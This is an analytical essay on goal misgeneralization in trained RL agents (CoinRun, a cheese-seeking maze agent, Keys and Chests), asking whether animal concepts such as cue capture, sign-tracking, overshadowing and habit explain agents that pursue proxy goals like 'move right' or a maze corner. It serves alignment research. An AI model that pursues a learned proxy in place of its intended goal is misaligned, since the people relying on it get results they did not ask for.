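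Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, but that figure compares how far each agent exceeds the random baseline (16.20 percentage points against 3.63). The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The researchers don't report how often it died on the way, or how an agent trained with randomly placed coins would have done on the same levels, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains.

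ACE has an advantage over regret-based training because it doesn't need a reward in the new levels, but it still needs images of levels where the coin isn't at the end. If the coin were at the end of every level the agent could explore, both reward functions would give the same scores, and there would be no difference to ask a person about.

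## Whether "cue capture" describes these agents

A signal for food can attract an animal so strongly that the animal loses the food. For example, pigeons peck at a light that comes on before food arrives, and they keep pecking even when every peck cancels the food. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level also loses a reward by going to something that used to accompany it. This comparison is an analogy, not a published finding, and Langosco and colleagues, who trained the agents, don't make it.

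### Pigeons, rats and chicks

In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal predicts an outcome that arrives whatever the animal does, as when a bell rings before a dog gets meat. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. Pavlov restrained his dogs during measurements, and *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that some of them might have approached the bell if they had been free to move.

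*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes how this happens in pigeons. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit up a small disc when food was due, and the pigeons came to peck the disc although the food arrived anyway. They started pecking reliably sooner than pigeons that had to peck to get food. A year later, Williams and Williams withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The pigeons pecked less but didn't stop, so they got less food than they could have. Reward for pecking can't explain why they continued, because food never followed a peck.

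Rats differ in whether they approach a signal for food. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) showed rats a lever for eight seconds and then delivered food to a tray in a different spot. The rats came from two lines, one bred for high activity in unfamiliar surroundings and the other for low. When the lever appeared, the high-activity rats went to it (sign-tracking), while the low-activity rats went to the tray (goal-tracking). Both lines learned at the same rate, so the low-activity rats had apparently learned just as well that the lever predicted food.

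The lever had also become more desirable to the sign-trackers. In a later test without food, the rats could make the lever appear briefly by poking their noses into a hole. Both lines did this, but the sign-trackers did it more.

These rats lost nothing by going to the lever, because the food came either way. Sign-tracking therefore counts as cue capture only when approaching the signal makes the animal lose its reward, as happened to the pigeons in the second experiment.

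*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an experiment in which 40 hungry chicks walked along a runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as they did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick. If the chick walked 10 cm towards the cup, the cup retreated by 20 cm, and if it walked 10 cm away, the cup followed by 20 cm. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it.

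Over ten days, these chicks reached the cup in 22% of trials if everything they could see moved with it, and in 35% if only the cup moved. Chicks whose cup moved half as far as they did reached it in 94% and 99% of trials, respectively. Once nothing moved, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks were able to walk to a food cup, and the earlier failures came from persistently walking toward a cup that this drove away.

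Hershberger proposed that an animal chooses what it wants to see, such as the food getting closer, and its muscles automatically correct any difference between that and what it sees. If the apparatus reverses the effect of walking, each correction makes the difference larger. Hershberger didn't explain the chicks' behavior by Pavlovian conditioning, but Dayan and colleagues later counted them among the animals whose Pavlovian approach defeats their own interests. Both accounts predict that the chicks will chase the cup, so the experiment doesn't show which is right.

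### A model of the pull towards a cue

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't predict the pigeons' behaviour, because it treats pecking and holding back as arbitrary actions and favours whichever earns more reward. Dayan and colleagues added a pull towards the cue that depends on how much reward the animal expects, whether or not approaching the cue earns any.

In their model, the pigeon learns three numbers: q_hold, the average reward for holding back; q_peck, the average reward for pecking; and v, the average reward over all trials. It holds back with probability

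p(hold) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q_hold − q_peck) − ωv])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a number into a probability, μ sets how strongly the pigeon favours the option that scores higher, and ω is the weight of the Pavlovian pull, from 0 to 1. The term ωv is subtracted because it favours pecking.

Suppose the food is worth 1. After enough trials, q_hold is 1 and q_peck is 0. The average reward v equals p(hold), because the pigeon gets food exactly when it holds back. If μ is 5 and there is no pull, the pigeon holds back in 99% of trials. If ω is 0.2, it holds back in 95%. If ω is 0.8, it settles at about 38%:

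σ(5 × [0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.376]) ≈ 0.38

The pigeon now pecks in 62% of trials, even though it values holding back at 1 and pecking at 0. It doesn't peck every time because losing food lowers v, which weakens the pull to peck. More training of the same kind wouldn't help, since the pigeon's estimates are already correct. It would improve only if ω fell, which Dayan and colleagues think might happen as an animal learns how well its Pavlovian responses work.

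Dayan and colleagues also simulated a maze of 8 × 12 squares with food behind a fence and, elsewhere, a light that had previously accompanied food. With a small ω, the agent went to the food. With a large ω, it went to the light first from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, the outcome depended on where it started, and they describe some of its paths to the food as "captured" by the light. But they programmed the attraction to the light into the agent and didn't study how it might arise through learning in the maze.

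In *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) found that ordinary reinforcement learning could not reproduce the sign-tracking rats either. It usually gives one value to a whole situation, so the lever and the tray can't have separate values. When they combined such a learner with one that plans ahead, both learners favoured going straight to the tray. To get sign-tracking, they had to give each object its own value and add that value as a bonus for approaching it. They could then reproduce both kinds of rat, and those in between, mainly by changing the bonus's weight.

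Engineers can build a similar component into an agent, and it may help. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), agents with a Pavlovian component learned to pass through gates earlier and more consistently than agents without one. The CoinRun and maze agents have no such component, so any similar pull would have to come from training.

### Four conditions for cue capture

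Dayan and colleagues don't offer a checklist, but their model and the pigeon experiments suggest four conditions for calling behaviour cue capture:

- The animal or agent approaches a distinct cue.
- The approach is driven by the reward that the cue predicts, so it weakens when the prediction does.
- The approach continues even though it costs reward and learning is still going on.
- Some other part of the animal or agent favours the better action.

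The last condition distinguishes cue capture from ignorance. A pigeon that had never learned that pecking cancels the food would also peck, but it would have no competing tendency to hold back.

### The CoinRun agent

The coin is the most obvious cue in CoinRun, and the agent generally ignores it. The wall at the end of the level is a better candidate for a cue that captures the agent, because it is visible and the critic's estimate of future reward is highest beside it. But when the agent could walk through the wall, it kept going. In Dayan and colleagues' model, a strong enough pull towards the wall would have kept the agent there or brought it back.

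The critic doesn't choose actions, so it couldn't have held the agent at the wall directly, but during training it reinforced actions that led to situations it rated highly. Dayan and colleagues describe a similar process in animals, called conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal of reward reinforces the actions that produce it. For example, rats poked their noses into a hole to see the lever. In the model, conditioned reinforcement helps animals learn useful actions, while the Pavlovian pull is separate and can interfere with those actions. If the wall's high value helped teach the agent to run right, that would be conditioned reinforcement, not capture.

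The agent does lose reward when it runs past the coin. But the network's weights were fixed during the tests, so we can't tell from them whether the agent would keep doing this if it were still learning. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent continue learning on levels with moved coins, and it turned back for the coin, but they had also given it a new reward function. The pigeons changed their behavior too little even though the experimenters' rule stayed the same throughout.

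Researchers could run a comparable experiment by continuing to train the agent on levels with the coin in the middle, and ending the episode without reward whenever it reached the right-hand end. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 just before the agent reaches the end. The episode then ends without reward, so δ is 0 − 9 = −9, and PPO makes that last step less probable. PPO has no term like the pigeon's ωv, which adds the expected reward back to the action. As long as the agent sometimes ran into the coin, it should gradually learn to stop for it. Earlier results suggest this too, since placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If the agent still ran past most coins after long training, the case for calling this cue capture would be much stronger.

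The agent also doesn't clearly have another part that favours the better action. The critic is the only obvious candidate, and on average its estimates hardly depend on whether a coin is visible. The actor and the critic respond differently to the wall, but neither favours going to a coin in the middle of the level.

### The maze agent

The top-right corner has no colour or shape of its own, so it is less distinct than a lit disc or a lever. But the mouse seems to head for it as a place. For instance, it went left in a maze where the way to the corner led left.

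Nobody has shown that the mouse goes to the corner because the network predicts reward there. Researchers could test this by checking, across many mazes without cheese, whether the mouse goes to the corner more readily when the critic's estimate there is higher. Even a strong correlation could have another cause, since the actor and the critic share most of their layers. A better test would be to change the shared activations to lower the estimate for the corner, then check whether the mouse goes there less readily.

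The maze agent comes closer than the CoinRun agent to having two competing influences. The n = 5 mouse detects cheese and usually goes to it, but sometimes passes it on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals, so one might say that the cheese-seeking part favours the better action and the corner captures the mouse.

The mouse differs from the pigeon in an important way, though. One reward signal trained its whole policy, and during training, moving towards the corner nearly always brought it closer to the cheese, so the influences of the corner and the cheese were both useful when they formed. The pigeon's pecking never earned food in the experiment where pecking made it lose food, and Dayan and colleagues attribute the tendency to peck to evolution. The mouse's weights were also fixed during the tests, so the tests don't show whether its preference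 for the corner would persist through further learning.

### Going to the tray instead of the lever

The agents look more like goal-trackers than sign-trackers, judging by where they go. They ignore a visible object that accompanied reward and go to the place where the reward used to arrive, though the maze agent does this only some of the time. Hershberger's chicks made the opposite mistake, leaving the right place to go after visible food. In the group where only the cup moved, each chick first learned to walk to the spot where the cup would meet it, which had a piece of shiny tape on the wall. Then the chicks began turning to the cup too early and chased it away, and every chick in the group got worse.

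The comparison with rats isn't exact, because the rats' lever and food were in different places, whereas in the games the coin or cheese is both the visible sign of reward and the place where it arrives. If an agent were a sign-tracker, approaching whatever object had accompanied reward, it would run to a moved coin and get full reward. Goal-tracking was not a mistake for the rats, since the food did come to the tray. To reproduce the agents' situation, an experimenter would have to deliver the food somewhere else and see whether the goal-trackers still went to the old tray.

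The similarity also doesn't extend to how the behaviour is learned. PPO learns from δ, the difference between the critic's prediction and what happened, and many neuroscientists think dopamine carries a similar signal in the brain. Flagel and colleagues found such a signal only in the sign-trackers, whose dopamine response to the lever grew during training while their response to the food shrank, as expected of a signal that measures surprise. They also trained rats on a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, then tested them without it. The high-activity rats hadn't learned to approach the lever, but the low-activity rats had learned to approach the tray as well as rats that never got the drug. So the agents behave like goal-trackers but learn by a rule like the one that seems to operate in sign-trackers.

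According to *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, sign-tracking depends on the animal's physiological state as well as on the kind of cue. The agents, by contrast, have nothing like hunger that could make the same coin or corner more attractive at one time than at another.

### The case for the label

A place can become a cue. Lesaint and colleagues point out that both kinds of rat chew and bite whatever they approach, whether lever or food tray. They therefore gave the tray its own learned value in their model, though a smaller one than the lever's. If a tray can become attractive this way, the walls around a maze's top-right corner might too. The lack of an obvious object there would then be a weak reason to reject the label "cue capture".

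The corner also continues to influence the mouse when it no longer perfectly predicts where the cheese is. A mouse that had learned exactly what earned reward would have stopped seeking the corner itself. However, heading for the corner still took the mouse along most of the route to the cheese, so ignoring it would have earned little extra reward. The pigeons, by contrast, kept pecking even though holding back would have earned them food in every trial.

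The mouse's choices look like those of Dayan and colleagues' simulated agent with an intermediate ω, which went to the food from some squares and to the light from others. Many kinds of competition would produce this pattern, though, because any policy that weighs two destinations by distance will choose differently in different mazes, whether or not a Pavlovian process attracts it to one of them.

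Another argument for the label is that the trained network's weights are fixed, so its tendencies are like an animal's inherited ones. Langosco and colleagues compare training with evolution, which selects for having descendants but has produced humans who tend to care more about food or love. Dayan and colleagues trace Pavlovian approach to evolution. On this view, the mouse's attraction to the corner corresponds to the pigeon's urge to peck, and the fact that reward shaped the attraction during training wouldn't count against the label. But the mouse's cheese-seeking would be inherited as well, and nothing in the mouse would correspond to the pigeon's learned knowledge that holding back earns food.

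The mouse's response to the cheese may be the most cue-like behaviour in the maze. Mini and colleagues think that being visually close to the cheese makes the mouse more likely to go for it. Dayan and colleagues mention a similar effect in dogs with food on the other side of a bent fence. Dogs released far from the food ran round the fence and ate the food, but dogs released close to the fence ran straight towards the food and couldn't reach it. If Mini and colleagues are right, the look of the cheese attracts the mouse in a comparable way, but this attraction leads the mouse to the reward, so it isn't capture.

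### The agent that chases pictures of keys

The closest match to cue capture comes from Keys and Chests, a game that Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

The agent still went for all the keys before opening the last chest. This didn't increase its total reward, and it meant opening chests later. If the detour took 100 steps, for example, discounting would reduce the value of a chest opened afterward by about 10%.

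Occasionally, the mistake was much more serious. The game displays the keys the agent is holding as small pictures in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures while there were still chests to open. It already had those keys, and the pictures were not objects in the maze, so it could not collect them. Like Hershberger's chicks, it pursued something it could see but never reach, and it lost a reward that was available elsewhere.

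In this behaviour, the agent approaches a distinct, visible cue that had accompanied reward, and loses reward by doing so. The coin and corner cases don't combine these features as clearly. The behaviour also resembles that of animals Breland and Breland described in 1961, which had learned to drop an object into a chute for food but later had trouble letting go of it. The agent also has to give up a key to get its reward. However, the agent still opened chests, and its mistake appeared when researchers changed the levels after training, whereas the animals got worse while they were learning.

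The other conditions remain unconfirmed. Langosco and colleagues don't report how often the agent chased the pictures or how the critic valued them. The agent's weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn that the pictures were out of reach. Nothing suggests that a separate part of the agent favoured the chests at those moments.

A simpler explanation is that the network responded to the pictures of keys in the display as if they were keys it could pick up, since both can activate the same convolutional filters. Training may have done little to correct this because there were so many chests that the agent could usually use a key soon after finding it. It would rarely have had several pictures in the display and few chests left to visit.

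Collecting keys had also been useful throughout training, while the pigeon's pecks had never earned food. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* helps explain why training didn't limit the habit. In its version of the game, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the proxy goal rewards keys as well as chests. On these levels, an agent pursuing the proxy would collect keys a little too early but still open chests, so it would lose very little. On levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys it couldn't use.

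Researchers could test whether the pictures attract the agent as cues by removing them from the display without changing the number of keys the agent holds. They could also move the display to a different corner. If the agent followed the pictures there, it would not simply be heading for the top right of the screen for some other reason. Further training with many keys and few chests would then show whether the agent learns to ignore the pictures.

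### Places and turns

Research on how rats learn mazes can help describe the difference between the CoinRun and maze agents. In 1996, Packard and McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same arm, and then tested them from the opposite arm. Rats that had learned the food's place would go to the same arm as before, which now required the opposite turn, while rats that had learned a response would make their usual turn and end up in the wrong arm. After about a week of training, most rats went to the food's place, but after about two weeks, most made their usual turn.

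The maze agent fits place learning, since it can go left when the corner is that way. The CoinRun agent looks more like a response learner. It kept moving right after passing the wall where the coin used to be, which would be odd if it had learned to go to that place. Nobody has started it at the right-hand end of a level that finishes on the left, the closest equivalent to starting the rats from the opposite arm.

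Langosco and colleagues make nearly the same distinction without mentioning the rats. They call the CoinRun actor's "move right" a directional proxy and the maze agent's corner a location proxy. They say the CoinRun critic also learned a location proxy, because it gives the highest value to being at the wall.

The comparison with rats adds the idea that a single learner can hold both kinds of knowledge. When Packard and McGaugh temporarily inactivated the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, in rats that had come to rely on the turn, the rats went to the place again. So they had still known where the food had been while they were relying on the turn. No such result exists for the CoinRun agent. Its critic favours the wall, but researchers haven't found an edit that makes the actor go to the wall and stop there. Researchers could test copies of the agents saved at different stages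 of training to see whether "move right" replaces an earlier tendency to head for a place. Neither place learning nor response learning explains why the agents ignore the object.

### Habits

Neuroscientists often call an action a habit if the animal repeats it without considering what it will achieve. In Dayan and colleagues' account, goal-directed behaviour comes from searching a model of what each action would lead to, while habits come from stored values or stored preferences among actions. A habit can therefore continue after the outcome has lost its value, until new experience changes what the animal has stored.

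This description fits the trained policy, a stored set of action preferences that doesn't change when the agent misses the coin. It also fits the CoinRun agent's tendency to keep moving right in a situation that never came up in training.

But an agent trained with coins in random places also acts out of habit, following the same kind of stored policy, and it goes to the coin. Habit therefore doesn't explain why one agent learned to pursue a place and the other an object.

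Researchers usually test for a habit in animals by making the reward less desirable, for example by feeding the animal beforehand. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats kept approaching the lever after the food had lost value, while their approaches to the tray were more sensitive to the change. Later research disputes such findings, according to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*. An agent with fixed weights would automatically fail this test. Its input doesn't include the reward, so its actions would stay the same if researchers reduced the coin's reward from 10 to 0 after training. In this respect the agents are unlike goal-tracking rats, even though they go to where the reward used to be.

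### Overshadowing and blocking

When several signals predict the same outcome, learning about one can limit learning about the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the best-known example, from Kamin in 1969. Rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. Kamin then added a light to the noise, and the rats learned little about the light because the noise already predicted the shock. This is called blocking. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) explains overshadowing, in which both signals are present from the start and each becomes a weaker predictor than it would have been alone.

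The Rescorla–Wagner rule, published in 1972, accounts for both effects. On each trial, the value Vᵢ of a signal that is present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ(R − ΣV)

where R is the outcome, ΣV is the sum of the values of all the signals present, and αᵢ measures how quickly the animal learns about signal i. If R is 1 and the noise already has a value of 1, the difference is zero and the light learns nothing. If both signals start at zero and the animal learns three times as quickly about one as about the other, they end up with values of 0.75 and 0.25.

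In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall appear together from the first training level, so overshadowing is the more accurate comparison. It fits the critic well, because the critic's average estimate did not clearly differ between images of the same stage of a level with and without a coin. Comparing these images is similar to testing how much a rat has learned about the light. The tall wall may have been easier to learn about than the small coin, so the critic may have attributed most of the value to the wall.

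Overshadowing explains the actor less well, because the rule describes what an animal expects, not what it does. The critic could value only the wall, and the actor could still run through it. The maze is also a problem for the explanation, because in animals the more noticeable signal usually gains more value, and the cheese is much easier to detect than the corner. Blocking would face a similar problem, since the effect became smaller when *PALMS* (2026) simulated it with a more noticeable second signal. The mouse might learn to move up and right before it learns anything about the cheese, and this habit might then block learning about the cheese. Nobody has published the evidence from early in training needed to show this.

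Brown and Young compare maze agents to conditioned animals. They write that their model of the agents strongly resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule and predicts both blocking and overshadowing. In their experiments, existing preferences held back new ones, but no place competed with an object. The experiments show that the effect can occur in such networks, but not that it caused the preference for the corner.

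### Shortcuts and misgeneralized goals

Research on image classifiers has a similar idea called shortcut learning. A network relies on a feature that is easy to learn and works in training, such as the background of a photograph, and fails when that feature stops being reliable. Langosco and colleagues draw this parallel. Brown and Young cite a possible mechanism called gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate the updates to a network and leave little pressure to learn others. Gradient starvation is similar to overshadowing, but it also applies to networks that have no critic and predict no reward.

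Shortcut learning describes the agents in both games, since "move right" and "go to the corner" worked nearly as well in training as pursuing the object. It also explains why more varied training helps. But it is hard to predict what will be easy for a network to learn. If the agent had gone to the coin, we could just as well have said that the coin's colour was an easy shortcut. Brown and Young also mention research suggesting that much longer training might overcome such effects. In levels where the shortcut works perfectly, something other than the reward would have to cause that change.

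Goal misgeneralization is a name for the outcome, whatever learning process produced it. It fits the CoinRun agent, the n = 1 mouse and the Keys and Chests agent, which all remain competent while pursuing something that doesn't earn the reward. The term doesn't require a distinct cue, a Pavlovian pull or a second controller. It also doesn't explain why the CoinRun agent learned a direction and the maze agent learned a place.

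The term fits the n = 5 mouse less well. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent must get low reward in the new conditions to qualify, but this mouse reaches the cheese in most mazes where it has to choose. Its trips to the corner look like goal misgeneralization, but it also goes to distant cheese, which shows that what it learned in a small part of the maze often carries over to the rest.
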